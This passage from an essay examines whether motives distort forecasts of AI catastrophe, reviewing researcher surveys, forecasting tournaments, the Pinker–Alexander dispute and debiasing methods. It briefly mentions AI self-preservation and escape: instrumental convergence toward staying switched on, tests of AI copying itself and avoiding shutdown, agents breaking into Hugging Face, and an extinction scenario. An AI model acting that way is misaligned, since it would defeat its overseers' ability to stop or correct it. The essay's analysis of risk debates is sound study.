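2. A member who stopped believing in the danger would lose these things.
3. Members therefore go on believing in it whether or not the evidence supports it.

Duncan gives good evidence for the first premise. The second is more doubtful. Arnold began the event in 2011 as a humanist holiday with songs about campfires and technology, so the friendships and rituals don't obviously depend on a high estimate of AI risk, though jobs at safety organizations depend on it more. Even if both premises are true, the high estimate could come first, since people who already think they may die soon have good reason to seek company. Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 percent and worried that his ceremony no longer helped people think about extinction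 in a healthy way.

Skeptics can also have an equally grand sense of mission. Someone who believes they are helping to build "the most magical age in human history" would lose that mission by concluding that the technology is too dangerous to build.

### Salaries and pride on the skeptical side

People worried about AI often say that its developers play down the danger because their income depends on it. This argument assumes that public fear of AI would lower the value of the developers' shares, for instance by leading to strict rules. The charge that warnings about AI are advertising assumes that fear raises the value of those shares. Fear can't do both to the same shares at the same time. A critic who accuses Amodei of exaggerating for profit and LeCun of minimizing for profit would have to explain why similar interests lead the two men to opposite claims.

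Alexander comes close to this mistake. After defending company leaders against accusations of greed, he adds in parentheses that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. That is worth knowing about LeCun, but Amodei runs an AI company too. The charge also doesn't apply to many skeptics, such as academics and journalists, who have no salary or equity in the industry, though they may have other reasons to dislike the warnings.

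Pride in one's life's work is harder to test. An engineer who has spent decades building AI would find it painful to conclude that it might kill everyone. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all won the same prize for the same kind of work, but only Hinton and Bengio now warn about its dangers, and Alexander says Bengio has expressed regret for his life's work. So pride does not always lead distinguished researchers to deny the danger, though three people are too few to show how strongly it usually influences them. Pride can also raise a researcher's estimate of the risk, because it is flattering to have invented something powerful enough to end the world.

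### Looking foolish

Scientists may also avoid talking about a danger for fear of sounding hysterical. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend toward "erring on the side of least drama", although they were usually accused of exaggerating. The researchers found that several important predictions had been too mild, and suggested that the scientific ideals of restraint and dispassion were partly responsible. In 2001, for example, the best estimates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) implied that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year over the following years. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. The panel's 2007 projections left out any future acceleration of the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. This was cautious in one sense,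 but a reader who took the projections as complete would have assumed there would be no acceleration.

Brysse and colleagues also found some predictions that were too alarming, though fewer. They chose cases to illustrate a tendency rather than sampling climate predictions at random, so their work can't show how common the tendency is.

AI researchers may feel the same pressure. For years, a computer scientist who talked about human extinction risked being taken for a science fiction fan. Even Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". People who have long dismissed the danger in public have another reason not to change their minds, because they would have to admit their mistake to everyone they mocked. If such feelings are common, researchers' public estimates are lower than their private ones.

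AI researchers also face pressure to overstate the risk. Hundreds of scientists have to agree on the text of an IPCC report, which favors cautious wording. Anyone can post a warning on X without getting others to agree, and a dramatic one reaches more people. Among people who work on AI safety, a low estimate may be the one that sounds foolish. AI researchers may understate the risk in joint reports and overstate it in posts, but this is a guess. Brysse and colleagues could compare predictions with measured sea levels, but nobody can check the probability of extinction this way. Researchers could instead give estimates both anonymously and under their own names. Higher anonymous estimates would suggest that they hold back in public, and lower ones would suggest that they exaggerate.

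### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had a long public argument that mixed claims about AI with complaints about people. Pinker had expressed doubts about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On September 20, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he thinks debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. On November 23, Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. One version of the scenario ends with an AI exterminating humanity.

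Pinker and Alexander disagree about intelligence. Pinker thinks the scenarios treat it as a quantity of power that can keep growing until it amounts to omniscience. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander says he needs only a simpler premise, which is that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last and nobody has a convincing reason why this should stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. Animal species that do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

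Alexander has the better argument about capabilities. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had trouble with simple sums, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a system that reasons far better than people might still need months of laboratory experiments to develop a weapon, which would give people time to notice. A system that is smarter than people also won't necessarily harm them. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The case for expecting extinction requires either that it does or that a capable system would have some other reason to act against people.

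In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) points out another factual disagreement. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand control of these to AI. Evidence on this could appear well before any catastrophe, for example if factories and power grids began to run without people who could shut them down.

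Both men also make remarks that have no bearing on AI. In a passage quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who worry about AI share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He says they build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions. That criticism is legitimate because a reader can examine each assumption, but the overlap in membership is irrelevant to whether the assumptions are true. In his open letter, Pinker rightly writes that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person, but he ignores that distinction in his aside about membership.

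Alexander accuses Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker denies calling Alexander names but stands by his view that most AI catastrophe scenarios are "preposterous". If Pinker did spread such claims, Alexander's complaint is fair, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

Alexander also lists occasions since 2019 when, by his account, Pinker doubted that AI would improve much. In 2023, for instance, Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. These failed predictions are a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's forecasts of AI progress. But they don't show why he made them, so Alexander goes beyond his evidence when he calls Pinker "stubborn"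 and his writing "dishonorable". Alexander's own predictions are also open to question. *AI 2027* is named for the year that he and his co-authors considered most likely when they published it in April 2025, although their median dates were somewhat later. Pinker points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away when he wrote.

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". The joke is an accusation of bias, and it would be justified if Alexander could not explain what evidence he based the number on or what would change it. But someone who calls extinction by AI preposterous is also making a very low estimate, and it is no less likely to reflect a mood because it is stated without a number.

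## What surveys, tournaments and structured debates found

Pinker and Alexander argued in public, where backing down is embarrassing. Other people have given their estimates anonymously, competed in forecasting tournaments or spent weeks discussing the question with opponents. If motives drive the disagreement, they should produce patterns in these results that researchers can look for. People at AI companies would answer differently from academics because of their salaries. Concerned people would overestimate the speed of AI progress out of dread, and skeptical people would underestimate it out of denial. Honest differences in knowledge could produce some of the same patterns, so no single pattern would prove that motives are responsible.

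### What AI researchers answer, and who answers

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest, conducted in 2024, appeared in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts has examined it closely for bias. In answer to one question, respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

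Some of the answers contradict each other in ways that have little to do with motives. A randomly chosen group was asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Wording also affected dates. The median researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same milestone, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns of such framing effects. A moderate bias from hope or fear is hard to detect when wording alone can move an answer by 69 years.

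Most respondents did not dismiss the outcome they thought less likely. About 68 percent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among those who expected more harm than good, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. People who badly wanted to believe in one future would probably give the other a lower chance. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the claim that most AI researchers do so holds only for some versions of the question.

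Critics object that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 15 percent did. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic wondered whether the survey was worth its cost, given the likely selection bias. A defender replied that the critic had not quantified the bias, and that it affects comparisons between questions less than other uses of the results.

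A rough calculation shows how much response bias could matter. Suppose half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, and researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They would then make up a third of all the researchers contacted, or a sixth if they were five times as likely to respond. In either case, the true median would be below 5 percent, but thousands of AI researchers would still take the danger seriously.

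AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to think the bias was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, which should attract people with no special interest in the danger. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best check looked at respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Few of them can have joined to promote a cause, and their median was also 5 percent.

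This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the headline result. But it also raises doubts about the quality of the estimates, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as the whole sample. Perhaps they used 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". In a different study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts reasonably replies that a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million would type 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But nobody has tried this way of asking in a large survey of AI researchers, though it would cost little.

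Salaries do not seem to have made industry researchers dismiss the danger. When AI Impacts compared them with academics, the median estimate was at least 5 percent in both groups, though the medians may still differ above that level. The review mentioned above also notes that surveys of the whole field may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, because they are more likely to choose it as a career.

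In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Many of them would presumably have something to lose from a slowdown, so simple self-interest is a poor explanation for their answer. However, their answer was about policy, not the likelihood of a catastrophe.

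### Experts who have not heard the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skeptical experts had hardly heard the case for danger, although concerned people sometimes assume they have heard it and refuse to face it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. About 63 percent of those who answered had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and much of the argument for a loss of control depends on it. A third had never heard of the "AI alignment problem" or knew only the name.

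The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field suggests that better explanations of AI safety would help, which assumes that ignorance causes the lack of concern. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Some may also avoid the subject because it frightens them, as Witte's model of fear would predict. A single survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so a skeptic could argue that they worry because they don't understand the technology.

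Respondents fell into the two groups mentioned earlier, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could simply turn off a misbehaving system. These beliefs support one another logically, so group loyalty isn't needed to explain why they cluster. The differences between professions are a better test of motives. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) was defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

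| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If company salaries made people dismiss the danger, industry staff should be clearly more dismissive than academics. They were more dismissive on the first statement but less so on the other three, and they were the least likely of any group to call safety work a waste of time. Safety researchers' answers differed greatly from the other groups', which is what we would expect if people chose that career because they were already worried. The sample had fewer than 20 people in industry and even fewer in safety research, so only the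 largest differences deserve much trust.

Researchers' expectations about how fast AI will develop do seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. As in Anthropic's survey of its own employees, owning company shares, choosing an employer that fits one's existing views, and experience on the job could each explain the difference. The 25 interviews aren't enough to determine which does.

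### A tournament, and the forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which readers of an online forum argued about in 2023, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and it rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer.

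By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
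| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If dread had made the experts think disaster was near, their forecasts should have overestimated progress.

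Superforecasters may have underestimated AI progress because they didn't want to face it, or because they generally expect the world to change slowly. The second explanation would also account for their forecasts on green technology, where they again expected less change than the experts did but came closer to the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, their forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tons a year respectively, and the actual figure was 0.01. The experts' answers fit a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from the technology they study.

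How much should the AI results raise our trust in the experts? On the Olympiad question, they gave the outcome 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratios for the other three were about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, we could multiply them:

3.7 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 66.

If the four results were independent, someone who had thought the two groups equally reliable about AI progress would now favor the experts by 66 to 1. But the same surge in language models produced all four, so the evidence is much weaker. The results also concern what AI can do, whereas the groups disagree about whether capable AI would kill people.

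Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

Correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters did not lean toward either side of the dispute about extinction. If one camp consisted mostly of careless thinkers, its members should have scored worse, and they didn't. However, a person could forecast the price of hydrogen calmly and still reason badly about human extinction, and a general accuracy score would not reveal it.

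Superforecasters have since become less conservative about AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey began on April 20, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. All three groups expected the best model to manage tasks of between three and four hours at the same success rate by the end of the year.

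Superforecasters overtook the experts once the evidence came in, which would be surprising if they had been protecting themselves from the thought of powerful AI. They may still judge the danger of extinction to be small.

### Eight weeks of argument between opponents

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so strongly about AI risk. It paired 11 skeptical participants, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 concerned ones, all experts in the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, talked by video and in writing, and revised their forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reported the results, which later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025). In the table, "existential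 catastrophe" means extinction or the collapse of civilization.

| Median forecast | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
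| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group was much more stubborn than the other, since their forecasts changed by similar proportions when measured in odds. The concerned group's median fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptical group's rose by about a fifth. In percentage points, these changes were five and 0.02. Many participants said that arguments made during the project were not why they had changed their forecasts. At the end, moving the typical skeptic to the typical concerned participant's estimate would still have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

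The institute looked at four possible reasons for the disagreement, one of which was that the participants were not trying hard enough or did not understand each other. Motivated reasoners might well skim the opposing case or caricature it. But the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and the institute judged that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out an important claim, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The concerned group had begun its own summary with this claim. The skeptics might have left it out because it was inconvenient, or because they thought it followed from the rest.

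The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. They concentrated on questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. AI's near-term effect on the economy, which people often argue about, was not a strong crux.

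The 5 percent figure is an average over answers that may be very unlikely, so it does not mean that nothing could change these people's minds. The institute also points out that a single question is unlikely to close a large gap, because people who expected it to do so would already disagree less. Concerned participants would respond most to results about alignment, while skeptics would respond most to lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, because they distrusted theoretical arguments.

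Such commitments make it possible to test for motivated reasoning later. In 2023 the skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried, and the concerned participants said that years of progress without such demonstrations would make them less worried. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so the institute could ask the same people again. A skeptic who had said this kind of event would be worrying and then found a reason to ignore it would look much more like a motivated reasoner than someone who had never found such events worrying. So would a concerned participant who stayed just as worried through years in which tests found no dangerous abilities.

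The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. These outcomes are broader than extinction or collapse, so the similar estimates do not mean that the groups nearly agree about extinction. But skeptics who see a 30 percent chance of such severe harm are not avoiding the subject. Many of them also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

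A critic could answer that it is easy to admit a danger that lies centuries away. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 405 years later than the concerned group's, even though both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. Someone who wanted reassurance might put the danger that far off. The skeptics had arguments for the later date, such as the difficulty of physical work and a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people. The institute lists the gap among the things it would like to explain.

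The last explanation was that the two groups have different general views of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

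Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this difference was a bias. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only about AI, the reader wrote, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference came from the dispute itself, because a skeptic can point to a history without AI catastrophe, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why. The second explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to someone who predicted in 1940 that a single bomb could destroy a city.

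A third reader accepted that explanation but thought the concerned participants still had a stronger motive to hold their view. If they are right, they may be some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 1 in 1,000 to 2 or 3 percent. The reader therefore saw the failure to persuade such good forecasters as a strong sign that the arguments were weak. The difference in motive is probably real for these 22 people, since the superforecasters did not work in AI. But superforecasters have a reputation for resisting dramatic stories, and those in the earlier tournament resisted the story about AI progress for too long. The superforecasters also failed to persuade the concerned participants.

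The researchers wrote that so little convergence after so much discussion raises questions about how much people's beliefs depend on explicit arguments, and how much on worldviews that are hard to put into words or on "potentially non-epistemic factors." For the last of these, they cited research on motivated cognition, including Kunda's. This only suggests that motivated reasoning played a role, since the project did not measure anyone's wishes, and honest people with different starting beliefs can also stay far apart after seeing the same evidence.

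One result does point toward social influence. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. People might follow their peers to keep their friends, or because they reasonably think a well-informed colleague has noticed something they missed. Researchers could separate these motives by asking how participants would react if equally well-informed strangers changed their minds. Someone who cares only about the truth should respond about as much to strangers as to peers.

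### An evening at Harvard

Eight weeks of discussion raised the skeptical median by 0.02 percentage points, but about an hour of talk on March 11, 2026, moved a different audience much further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments.

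Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey before and after. They chose a probability range for extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent to a similar question without that assumption.

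People who attend an evening event about a book with this title are not a representative sample of the public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and note that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher numbers after a talk that argued for them, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker. Soares also co-wrote the study, which concluded, among other things, that events like his can shift opinion. The figures could still be accurate, since the method was simple and the paper lists its weaknesses, but it would have been better for an outside researcher to collect them.

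The pattern of changes fits learning better than it fits loyalty to a side. Whether people changed their estimates depended on how familiar they were with the subject. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them, as we would expect if the experts had already taken the arguments into account. People's estimates before the event did not significantly predict who changed their answer. If attendees had judged the talk by whether it suited what they already thought, we would expect the worried ones to have become more worried and the doubters to have resisted.

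The increase is also what we would expect if newcomers are easy to persuade. A skilled speaker on the other side might have lowered the same 15 people's estimates by just as much. The attendees also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that they had updated their beliefs, but people can leave a moving speech more confident without having learned anything. A better experiment would randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally able skeptic, with a follow-up survey a month later.

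### Where the stated arguments diverge

Most people who argue about AI never take part in a tournament or an experiment, but many explain their views at length in interviews. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, which could be claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgments. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and found nothing the models had made up.

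The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in over 9,000 pairs and looked for the premises where each pair first conflicted. They compared how often each kind of premise was involved in these conflicts with how often it occurred in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
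| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many well-behaved AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that people could not recover from a failure that caused extinction.

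Values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed over what a real relationship is. The difference was based on a small number of conclusions and was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the method can detect conflicts over values when they are present. The method also covers premises that speakers imply without stating, so the low figure for existential risk is unlikely to be due only to speakers not mentioning their values. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also differed mainly in what they expected to happen.

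Pessimistic arguments on the podcast averaged 5.85 premises, against 5.47 for optimistic ones. The difference is small, but Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to make a fuller case. This fits the view of the reader who thought that people who predict a break with history have more to explain.

Hidden motives could drive the debate without showing up in the podcast. Koçak and colleagues stress that they analyzed only the reasoning people expressed, which may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinions. Kunda's motivated reasoners would try to persuade a neutral observer with claims about causes and forecasts, rather than by saying that they would lose their friends or couldn't bear the conclusion. These claims are also the hardest to check today, so a person with a motive could adopt them without being caught in an obvious error. A guest who is wrong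 about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually may not find out for years, whereas someone would point out a mistake about what current systems can do within hours.

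## How forecasters can correct for dismissal and alarm

Outsiders can seldom tell when a motive has influenced a forecast, so forecasters have to check their own reasoning for one. They can do this in six steps, which are the same for skeptical and concerned people. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, mostly on other subjects, but no one has tested the whole procedure on AI catastrophe.

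### 1. Fix the outcome and the date

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of "doom" can refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that no standard method exists for calculating them. This vagueness can suit either camp. A concerned person can use the broadest meaning to argue that doom is likely and the narrowest to argue that nothing could be worse. A skeptical person can argue that extinction is far-fetched and then assume that the same argument rules out permanent disempowerment.

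In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a question that leaves less room for motivated reasoning. They asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. AI counted as a proximate cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year. A loss of control that left billions of people alive would not count, so forecasters who also worry about that need a separate question.

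How much people seem to disagree can depend on which outcome they are asked to forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. For the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the less severe outcome.

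Forecasters should also give a number, because words like "low" cover very different probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives an example in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a podcast host that she was an optimist about extinction from AI, then put the chance at about 15 percent. Vague words also let people reinterpret their forecasts afterwards. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) warns that hindsight can change what forecasters remember meaning by a phrase such as "fair chance".

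Forecasters should give their estimate before discussing how bad the outcome would be or what governments should do about it. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, the proposed remedy changed how much warming Republicans expected, and the same could happen with AI. But forecasters still have to state what policy they assume. Otherwise, those who want a low estimate can assume strict regulation, and those who want a high one can assume none. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the harm from each risk under two scenarios, one of which assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

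### 2. Use several reference classes and a causal breakdown

Some people doubt that anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on the reference class. A forecaster can therefore put AI in several classes and average their base rates, but the forecaster's wishes can easily influence the choice of weights.

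| Reference class | Rate of catastrophe | Skeptical person's weight | Concerned person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful new technologies | 0.1% | 80% | 10% |
| Disasters that specialists predicted decades ahead | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Species that met a more capable species | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 2.3% | 19.5% |

The two people accept the same rates, and each can defend their weights, but one estimate is more than eight times the other. It would be harder for them to pick weights that give the answer they want if they chose the weights before looking up the rates and let an opponent add a reference class. They should also report how much the estimate changes when the weights change. The record of past technologies needs particular care because anyone who can consult it lives in a world where humanity survived. It would show no extinctions even if some of those technologies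 had been very risky.

Examples of rare events can also influence an estimate. In the survey from Karger's research described earlier, the examples lowered the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, so neither figure reliably measures their belief.

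Examples of events with known probabilities can also help. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and Karger said he did not yet know whether examples improve forecasts on average. A forecaster who uses them should include common events as well as rare ones, so that the choice of examples does not suggest an answer.

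A causal breakdown splits the outcome into steps and estimates each. Here the choice of steps can decide the result. Suppose a skeptical person lists six things that must all happen before AI can cause a catastrophe, and gives each a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent.

A concerned person lists four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80 percent chance:

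1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent.

Each number behind these results seems moderate. Since both breakdowns describe the same event, a forecaster should build one of each kind and look for the mistake if their results differ. The skeptical person may have left out other routes to catastrophe, or the concerned person may have counted a safeguard as essential when another could have replaced it.

Teams can find out where they disagree by breaking a forecast into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which each expert estimates every part of the model alone and gives written reasons. The experts then discuss the parts on which they differ most and estimate again. Making the first estimates in private also keeps the most confident speaker from influencing everyone else's.

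### 3. Consider the opposite

Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer trying to refute arguments that contradict their beliefs. Resolving to be fair may not help much, because most people already think they are being fair.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, led people to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by using materials that made it more noticeable. This reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, both in an experiment on how people take in new evidence on social issues and in one on how they test an impression of someone's personality.

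Forecasters can ask whether they would find the same evidence persuasive if it pointed the other way. For example, if an AI agent tries to copy itself to another computer in 3 of 100 test runs, a skeptic might object that the scenario was artificial. The skeptic can then ask whether they would have made the same objection if the agent had never tried, or would have cited the test as good news.

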